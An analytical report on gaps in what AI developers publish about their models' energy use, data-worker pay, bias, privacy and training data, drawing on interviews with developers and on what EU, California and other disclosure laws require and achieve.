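Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* describes another approach, which Microsoft researchers took in 2026. They estimated energy use from the power of the machines, the number of requests the machines handle together and the speed at which they produce text. Outsiders can use this method to test different assumptions about a closed model, but the result still depends on guesses about hardware and traffic that the developer could replace with records.

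### Why pay is harder to estimate

AI21's 2024 disclosure contains far less information about labour than about energy. The company didn't disclose what its data workers earned, which countries they worked in or who employed them. AI21 said it had made checks on protections for workers, but that its contracts didn't allow it to publish the details. It could share them only with customers who signed a confidentiality agreement, so researchers and journalists couldn't use them to assess how AI21's suppliers treated their workers.

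Some answers are also hard to reconcile. AI21 wrote that outside organisations helped filter and augment its data, but elsewhere in the report it said that it did no data augmentation. It also answered that no third parties were involved in developing the model. Different definitions might explain these discrepancies, but readers have no way to check.

AI21's instructions to a contractor describe up to 15,000 test prompts, with three people judging each answer, for a total of up to 45,000 judgements. If each judgement took five minutes, the job would take 3,750 hours. Wages would be about $27,000 at $7.30 an hour, the rate published for the StarCoder model, or about $188,000 at $50 an hour, which might be closer to the rate for the experts with doctorates whom AI21 also wanted.

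This estimate of pay is much weaker than the ones for energy. A chip's rated maximum limits its electricity use, but nothing similar limits how little or how much a contractor pays. An hourly rate can also mislead if the contractor pays by the task. Someone who earns $10 for an hour of labelling, after spending 20 unpaid minutes looking for tasks, earns $7.50 an hour overall.

Workers were also instructed to look for toxic and malicious answers and to write better versions of the bad ones. Reading such material all day can be distressing. AI21's public answers don't show whether the contractor limited workers' exposure or offered counselling.

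Workers who moderate content can tell researchers and journalists what they earn and how the job affects them, so Reuel and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that only developers can report authoritatively on moderation labour. Their claim is closer to the truth when it comes to linking pay and working conditions to a particular model. A contractor may work for several developers, and its staff may not know which company will use their labels, let alone which model.

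Assessments of labour standards are also hard to link to a particular model. Fairwork's principles cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and an assessor can check a contractor against them by reviewing documents and interviewing staff. But the result describes only that contractor at the time of the assessment. To apply it to a model, a reader also needs to know that the developer used the contractor, for which tasks and when.

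If a developer publishes its instructions to workers, as AI21 did for Jurassic-2, a worker who recognises them could connect the job to the model. A list of contractors for each model would be simpler. Developers could publish one without collecting new wage data, and researchers would know whose workers to interview.

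## What developers and readers of reports say in interviews

Published documents can show that a developer left out its energy use or bias tests, but they seldom explain why. In September and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues asked ten people who work on AI models and evaluations why developers omit this information. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing about it.

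### Who the researchers spoke to

Of the ten interviewees, five worked at companies, two at non-profits and one for a civil society group, and two were academics. At most seven therefore fit the paper's description of them as representatives of for-profit and non-profit developers. Seven of the ten were in the US, and the others were in Canada, France and the UK. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, and response rates were much lower outside Europe and North America. Nobody in China took part, so the interviews can't explain why Chinese developers' release reports score lower than American ones.

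Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The interviewers showed participants charts of the reporting trends, then asked what explained them. The charts gave people something specific to discuss, but also encouraged them to explain a general decline, part of which came from new developers entering the market. One researcher later picked quotes that gave context to the figures. The quotes are good evidence of which explanations people in the field find believable, but not of how common each one is.

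The interview questions also covered whether an organisation had run evaluations that it hadn't reported, and why. Answers would help readers distinguish tests that a developer never ran from tests that it kept private, but the paper's results section doesn't report any. Because the interviewees were anonymous, readers can't check whether the person who called the environment a touchy subject worked at a company that had stopped publishing its emissions, and no public document could confirm the motive for stopping.

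### Politics, reputation and staff

The interviewee who said bias was downplayed added that it still got "reasonable" consideration. An academic gave a different reason for the gap, saying that bias depends heavily on context and that evaluations for it don't exist. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and some of those studies describe a similar problem. Practitioners struggled to define a fair output for generative models, which can produce almost anything and may affect groups that nobody has identified yet.

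The political explanation fits Meta's decision to emphasise political lean when it launched Llama 4. It fits less well with the recovery in bias reporting in the third quarter of 2025, as the interviews were starting. That recovery is based on few releases, so it doesn't refute the explanation, but a hostile political climate didn't stop every developer from reporting on bias.

Interviewees disagreed less about sensitive content. One academic said companies concentrate on toxicity because it threatens their reputations more than bias and unequal performance do. Someone at a startup said sensitive content was easier to define and measure, at least for a particular culture. Both reasons probably matter. Outside evaluators have no product to protect, yet about half of their entries in the dataset concern sensitive content, so ease of measurement probably explains part of the attention.

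An interviewee at a non-profit mentioned a lack of research staff, and one at a company said that designing new evaluation frameworks took a lot of time. Limited staffing is a plausible constraint for a small organisation, although non-profits' release reports scored the same on average as companies'. It is less convincing for OpenAI, which has enough staff to produce a long chapter on dangerous capabilities.

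The interviewee who talked about downplaying bias also said that evaluations often run only if they help people adopt the product, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". Few customers ask what data labellers earn, so a company that works this way has little commercial reason to find out.

### Are the gaps due to difficulty or priorities?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gaps have different causes. They attribute the lack of reporting on privacy and labour to the absence of reliable methods, which makes the work hard even for a willing developer. Developers' earlier reports had shown that environmental reporting could be done, so Reuel and colleagues attribute its decline to lower priority.

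Missing methods and unpublished figures need different remedies. Research funding can produce a new method, but it won't persuade a developer to publish a figure it already has.

Competition is fiercer than it was in 2022, and rivals can use an energy figure to estimate how much computing a developer used, so reporting may no longer be as easy as the argument about the environment assumes. If a developer reports 7 million kilowatt-hours and rivals know that it used 700-watt chips, they can work out that training took about 10 million chip-hours, ignoring overhead. BigScience didn't have this worry about BLOOM because it published the chip-hours itself.

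Many developers also rent their chips. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't disclose even the zip code of a data centre, and without a location a developer can't look up the carbon intensity of the local grid. This makes it hard to calculate emissions accurately. But a developer that rents chips by the hour can still estimate its energy use from the hours it paid for and the chips' rated power, as outsiders do. It could then apply a national average for carbon intensity, as AI21 Labs seems to have done, and state that it used an average.

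Dependence on cloud providers doesn't explain Google's record either. Google runs its own data centres, yet its release report for Gemini 2.5 left out environmental impact, which some of its earlier reports had covered. Its later study of energy per prompt shows that it could measure energy use. Lower priority or greater secrecy is a better explanation. Anthropic and Mistral had no earlier environmental reporting to cut back, so the question for them is why they never began it.

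Outside evaluators, Google and OpenAI have all published privacy tests, so the claim that there are no reliable methods for testing privacy is doubtful. These tests may miss many kinds of leak, but bias tests have similar weaknesses and developers publish them more often.

Technical difficulty is an even weaker explanation for the lack of reporting on labour. The distress that moderation causes is difficult to measure, but hourly pay, the country where the work is done and the contractor's name are already on record. Deng and colleagues describe industry teams that have written internal guidelines on annotators' pay, changed pay structures and provided mental health resources, so some companies have information they could publish. AI21 attributed its nondisclosure to confidentiality terms in its contracts, which a developer could renegotiate. Interviewees mostly said that labour was overlooked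 and deserved more discussion, which suggests low priority more than technical difficulty.

### What people who write the documents say

Documentation seems to have become more common inside companies. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2018 to 2022 often reported a lack of documentation, because few people saw its importance or had a reason to write it. More recent studies describe staff whose job includes documentation, and for some of them it counts towards their performance targets.

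This doesn't contradict the fall in published reporting, since a company can keep thorough records and release little of them. The studies also cover many kinds of companies, most of which don't train foundation models. The review gives the share of studies with US participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all of them had written studies that qualified for the review.

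Teams use different documentation standards, nobody is clearly responsible for keeping documents current, and staff can't update them as fast as models change. Some practitioners worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise. More than 120 of the studies report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

*Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines factsheets that AI vendors fill out for government buyers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks companies that want to sell it AI systems to answer the factsheet's 23 open questions. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 completed factsheets.

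Sixteen of the 39 vendor factsheets got the top mark for describing intended use and its limits, but 22 got the lowest mark for training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Over half gave no performance results. One vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time, which may interest a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate or fair.

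The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors saw the factsheet partly as an advertisement, because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. They also feared that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain anything vendors told a government. One vendor called its methods "our edge" and said it wouldn't put them on the form.

Others didn't have the information. Many vendors build their products on a foundation model such as GPT-4 and can't describe training data that the model's developer has never disclosed. A city that asks about the data behind its new chatbot may therefore get no answer, even if the vendor is willing to give one. Some interviewees suggested adding standard options to the form for common foundation models, but these would help only if the models' developers supplied the information.

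The vendors had at most 200 staff, so their fears may not be typical of Google or OpenAI, which have far larger legal teams. But their answers show that naming an audience isn't enough to make a document useful. The factsheet is meant for buyers deciding whether to purchase, and vendors still left out much of what those buyers needed.

### What readers need from a report

Between February and April 2026, Reuel and colleagues held interviews for the Evaluation Cards project with people who use evaluation results. The paper gives the number of interviews as both 10 and 12, and it lists 12 participants. Five had policy roles, three of whom also did technical work, and the rest were evaluators, engineers and researchers. Seven were in North America, three in Europe and two in Asia.

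The interviewers first asked what people were trying to decide when they looked at a result, and then what information they needed at a minimum. Four concerns kept coming up.

| Concern | Who raised it | What a reader can't do without the information |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Nearly all technical and most policy interviewees | Run the test again |
| Completeness | Mainly policy interviewees | Judge what a score means for a decision |
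| Provenance | All policy interviewees | Tell a developer's own result from an independent one |
| Comparability | Both groups | Compare scores from different sources |

Reuel and colleagues distinguish details that people needed to do their work from those that were only helpful. Which details are essential probably depends on the task. An engineer can't properly repeat a test without its settings. A policy adviser may never need the exact temperature setting, but does need to know whether anyone recorded it and whether the developer produced the score. Policy interviewees said that people in their field had little time to piece together technical results and needed clear conclusions.

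Evaluation Cards show the same record in two ways. The research view lists each missing setting, while the summary view has a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Interviewees generally liked the tool, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. But the researchers had built the tool themselves and recruited the interviewees through their own networks, so the praise is weak evidence that the tool is useful.

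The four concerns are about whether a reader can trust and use a score, not which impacts developers should report. The interviews don't show how many of these readers would want information about emissions or wages, or how they would use it.

### Whom disclosure is for

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should start by identifying who a report is for and what decision it should inform. Investors need to know about financial risks, governments need evidence for policy and enforcement, and civil society groups need to know how a company affects people, so no single report can serve them all. A benchmark score may help a researcher or customer but is unlikely to mean much to an investor.

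Wallace and Allison-Hope borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule and use the same methods each year, so that readers can compare results. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted similar disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

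This approach could make reports shorter and more useful. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the factsheet worked poorly partly because people expected it to advertise a product, support a technical assessment and start a conversation at once. But it is hard to decide who the main users are. A company writing for investors may conclude that labellers' pay is immaterial unless it could lead to a scandal or lawsuit, while a labour researcher would consider it material even without those risks.

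Documentation may also be useful without a defined audience. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 studies of their use. They found that documentation can inform outsiders, help colleagues work together, prompt them to think about ethics and support good practice. For example, an employee who has to fill in a field on wages might ask the contractor about them for the first time. An internal form could have the same effect, so this supports writing documentation more than publishing it.

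A stronger reason to publish is that developers can't predict who will use the information. Morand and colleagues' energy estimates, for example, relied on chip counts and training times that many developers had probably listed as ordinary technical details. A rule that limited disclosure to what one reader needed to make decisions could have excluded those details.

An incomplete document can still be useful if the reader can ask questions. One agency employee told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted that the question wasn't a trap, and the two sides could then work on the problem. Unlike large buyers, members of the public usually can't have this kind of conversation with a developer. Private answers may be franker because competitors don't see them, but they are also hidden from researchers and the workers concerned.

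Different views of the same record, like those in Evaluation Cards, would let a developer publish details for specialists and a short summary for everyone else. This works only for information the developer has recorded. If the developer leaves out wages because investors don't need them, a labour researcher won't find them in either view.

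## Whether disclosure laws have closed the gaps

Laws in the EU and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but they have done much less to close the other gaps in release reports. EU law requires many developers to record a model's energy use, though only regulators can ask to see the figure. None of the laws below requires a developer to publish bias results, the cost of training or what data workers earned.

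### What each law requires

The EU AI Act imposes the widest duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, these developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

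The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before the duties began.

The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but the duties for general-purpose models still apply, according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendments also gave companies a broader legal basis for using sensitive data, such as race or religion, to look for bias. This removes one obstacle to testing but doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

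| Law | What developers must disclose | Who receives it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Training methods, test results, computing and energy use | Regulators, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, customer information | Capabilities, limits, and the type and source of training data | Companies building on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Data sources and processing, on a set template | The public | 2 August 2025 |
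| California AB 2013 | Twelve kinds of information about training datasets | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, and incidents within 15 days | The public (framework), state authorities (incidents) | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | The public (framework), state authorities (incidents) | 1 January 2027 |
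| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | The public and state authorities | Start of 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the last three laws. New York's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three are about severe safety risks, so a company could comply without mentioning stereotypes, electricity or wages.

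### Which impacts the duties cover

| Impact category | Must the public see it? | Can regulators see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | No | In part: methods for finding bias in training data, and any test results |
| Sensitive content | In part: removal of illegal content from training data | In part: any test results |
| Unequal performance | No | In part: any test results |
| Environmental cost | No | In part: energy, but not emissions or water |
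| Privacy | In part: use of personal or user data | In part: sources of training data |
| Financial cost | No | In part: computing used and training time |
| Data and moderation labour | No | No |

The right-hand column follows the list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. Developers must describe their evaluations and results to regulators, in more detail if the model poses systemic risks. The list doesn't specify which social impacts to test for, and a developer that never tested for stereotypes has no results on them to report.

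Business customers get less, since the list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* has no item on energy, bias or labour. However, developers that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to answer customers' questions about a model's limits, normally within 14 days. A company planning a chatbot for Nigeria could therefore ask how well a model answers in Yoruba, but only that company would receive the answer.

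Developers of open models don't have to write either kind of documentation unless the model poses systemic risks. They still have to publish the training-data summary.

### An energy figure that stays private

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form that developers can use to meet the EU AI Act's documentation requirements. They enter the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and describe how they measured or estimated it. For the model's use after training, they must report the amount of computation in a benchmark test. This is less informative about energy use because different chips use different amounts of electricity for the same computation.

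A developer can enter "N/A" for training energy if its computing provider withholds essential information, but should then state what is missing. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees described providers that won't disclose where their data centres are, and this exception covers such cases.

The form marks the energy fields for regulators but not for business customers. Regulators don't receive the figures automatically. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has to request specific items and give a legal reason, and everyone who receives them must keep them confidential. Signatories agree to keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market, so a figure could stay in a company's files for ten years without any outsider seeing it.

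The duty to document energy use weakens the excuse that publishing this information would take too much extra work, because a developer already needs either a figure or an explanation of why it doesn't have one. The code encourages developers to consider making the documentation public but doesn't require it.

A figure that isn't public is also hard to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament who want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about computing use. Their concern is safety, but the same capacity would help regulators check energy figures.

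Some of this information might become public later. The Commission has the power to set a standard method for measuring energy use. It has also commissioned a study that could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

### How many developers published an EU summary

There is no official register of training-data summaries, so researchers have had to search for them. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has done the most thorough search. Its first review, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. After widening the search in January 2026, the lab found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled a summary but didn't have the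 official title.

| | January 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Latest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries found | 5 | 39 | 80 |
| Models thought to lack a required summary | Not counted | 20 | 46 |

The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest figures come from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The six large companies that had no summaries in January now account for 28 of the 80.

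Compliance hasn't clearly improved since August, when summaries made up about two thirds of the combined total (39 of 59). They make up slightly less in the latest list (80 of 126). These shares are rough because one summary can cover several models. The latest list also includes summaries that weren't due until 2027, for old Microsoft models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2.

Google has 14 of the 46 models thought to lack a summary, more than any other company. The summaries it publishes for whole families of models may cover some of them. Anthropic has summaries for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, but the researchers found none for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6. OpenAI has one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

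IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, also appear on the list of missing disclosures, IBM with four models and Writer with two. The researchers call the list preliminary, and the index scored an earlier IBM model. Still, a company that answers the index's questions in detail may not have published what the law requires.

By August the researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The latest list adds Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not listed under either found or missing summaries, so the missing list is probably incomplete.

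### How the researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the EU template into 242 checks, such as whether a developer had given its name and, separately, its contact details. They score each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it isn't, then multiply the score by a weight for how important the item is. They average the results into a transparency grade, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, for whether readers can find, understand and act on it.

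Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 15 got an A or B for transparency, 46 got a C and three got a D (plus grades are grouped with their letter). Grades for usefulness were lower, with 11 As and Bs, 26 Cs and 27 Ds and Fs. Every graded summary from the six large companies got a C or C+ for transparency, and none got higher than a C for usefulness.

A low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and counted the template's optional items as mandatory. One person scored each of the first five summaries and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but agreement reached this way is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people scoring separately, as Reuel and colleagues' annotators did.

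The grades also favour developers with simple data sources. Questions that don't apply can't lower a score, so a company that licensed all its data can lose marks on fewer questions. Bria AI, which trains its image models on licensed data, got an A for usefulness in the first review although its summary disclosed relatively little.

### What a typical disclosure looks like

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". In late 2025, Google had not yet published a summary on the EU template, and its model card for Gemini 3 Pro described the training data in a short passage. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critical article from the European digital policy group Open Future, quotes the passage, which includes "other datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business operations".

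That phrase could cover customer records, a purchased photo archive or almost anything else. A photographer could not tell from it whether Google had used their pictures. Google has since published a summary for Gemini 3 Pro. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness.

The August review found similar problems in many of the official summaries:

- The template requires developers to list website domains they crawled, but the researchers found no company that had named specific websites.
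- Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version. With the version, a researcher could at least estimate how much Swahili or Yoruba the developer started with.
- Some companies, including Mistral, didn't name their web crawlers (the programs that collect pages), so site owners didn't know which ones to block.
- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did.

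xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention child sexual abuse material in its section on removing illegal content. This is a serious omission for a reader concerned about sensitive content, but it doesn't show that xAI failed to remove such material.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, focusing on those that had published no summary or hadn't answered earlier informal questions. Companies that ignore repeated requests risk a fine.

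### California's training-data statements

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022. Developers must post on their websites how they acquired and cleaned their data, and whether it includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets.

OpenAI's statement is short and touches on all twelve required subjects, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), while Anthropic's is more structured. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes OpenAI's list of sources as public web pages, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and data from users. Orr points out that copyright holders can't tell from the list whether OpenAI used their work, and that nobody can use such statements to compare how the data might affect different groups. Human-labelled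 data is the closest the description comes to mentioning labour.

The business news site PYMNTS similarly reports that both companies' statements are broad and leave out details of particular datasets. A blog post, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, concludes that Anthropic's statement obviously fails the spirit of the law. The writer nonetheless sympathizes with the industry's copyright arguments and criticizes AB 2013 for demanding precision about unimportant details.

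A vague statement may still be legal, since the law requires little detail. Goodwin also thought that many developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic published and would probably base their own statements on it. If so, the first two statements could matter more in practice than the wording of the law. Nobody seems to have counted how many developers have posted a statement, so California has no equivalent of the EU figures.

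### The developers' case

The most developed objection concerns trade secrets. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued to block it (Goodwin, 2026). The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

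A company's choice of data can be valuable, and a precise list would reveal some of it to rivals. But both laws let companies withhold details. California requires only a high-level summary, and the EU template accepts broad ranges for the amount of data, a concession that Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises. xAI has since published EU summaries for two Grok models, so it can evidently disclose some information about its data.

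The best-graded summaries, from developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, show that developers can use the template. They are weaker evidence that developers can fill it in without revealing trade secrets, because developers that already share most of their work have fewer secrets to protect. Nvidia's B for transparency on its Nemotron models is more relevant, although Nvidia makes most of its money from chips rather than models.

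Google is concerned that such details could help someone poison its data by planting harmful material for a model to learn from. That concern is reasonable for sources that a developer will collect from again, but it doesn't apply to the copy of Common Crawl used for an existing model, because an outsider can't change that copy.

The risk of lawsuits probably explains much of the vagueness. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, as Wan and colleagues note, so a company has good reason to avoid listing works it may not have had permission to use. But one of the stated purposes of the EU summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so this risk isn't a good argument for letting companies disclose little.

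A better objection is that compliance burdens small firms. Goodwin (2025) advised companies subject to AB 2013 to document their datasets at every stage, going back to January 2022. They may also need audit trails, and lawyers to judge which updates count as substantial changes. A start-up that kept poor records four years ago can't easily recreate them.

Small developers wrote most of the best EU summaries, while large companies with far more staff got Cs. The grades don't show that writing a summary was easy for everyone, because small firms that found it too hard may never have published one. But the grades do make it difficult for OpenAI or Google to blame poor disclosure on the workload.

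Another problem, according to Orr, is that a list of data wouldn't explain the choices behind it. For example, web crawlers can favour older, well-linked pages in English. A complete list could show that a dataset contains little Yoruba, but not whether the developer had looked for more. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares these rules to nutrition labels on food, which also have practical problems. These are reasons to ask for more than a list of sources, but the list still has some value.

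### Have the laws changed what developers publish?

The EU summaries are the clearest sign that disclosure laws have had an effect. The template didn't exist before July 2025, and developers had no other reason to fill it in. The timing also suggests that enforcement mattered. The six large companies had published no summaries by January 2026, five months after the duty began, but most had done so by the time the Commission could impose fines.

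The template's late release may also explain the delay. The Commission published it only nine days before the duty took effect, and Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what it required. They might have published in 2026 even without the threat of fines.

The summaries may repeat what developers had already published, though OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives amounts of audio and video data that aren't in the system card. To find out whether the public learned more, researchers would need to compare each summary with what the same developer had published about its earlier models. Nobody seems to have done this across many developers.

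Researchers also need to search the right documents. If a developer moves its description of training data from the system card to the EU summary, researchers who read only system cards will wrongly record a decline in disclosure.

Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code of practice scored slightly higher on their 2025 index than those that hadn't. This doesn't show that the code made them more open. Signing is voluntary, so the signatories may already have been more willing to disclose. The researchers began contacting companies in April 2025, before the final code came out in July, and they don't report how much each group's scores had changed since the previous year. The index also covers only 13 companies, so one very high scorer, such as IBM, can raise a group's average considerably.

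The details fit poorly with the idea that the code caused the difference. Most of the difference came from disclosures about what happens after release, such as companies' explanations of their usage policies. If the code's documentation form had been the cause, the difference should have appeared mainly in training data, computing and energy, which take up much of the form. Even in those areas, the code might have had little effect on public scores, because it lets companies keep the form private.

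Reuel and colleagues' count of release reports also gives little evidence of whether disclosure laws have closed the gaps. Reporting partly recovered in late 2025, just as the EU duties began, but only in subjects on which EU law didn't require developers to publish results. Reporting on the environment didn't improve, even though developers now had to document energy use. The count also ended long before the EU could fine anyone.

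A stronger test would follow the same developers over several years and compare subjects the law requires them to disclose with subjects it doesn't. If disclosure of training data improved while disclosure of energy and wages stayed the same, the law would be a likely cause, because a general change in openness would probably affect all three. The 2025 index is a possible starting point, since companies scored lowest on training data.
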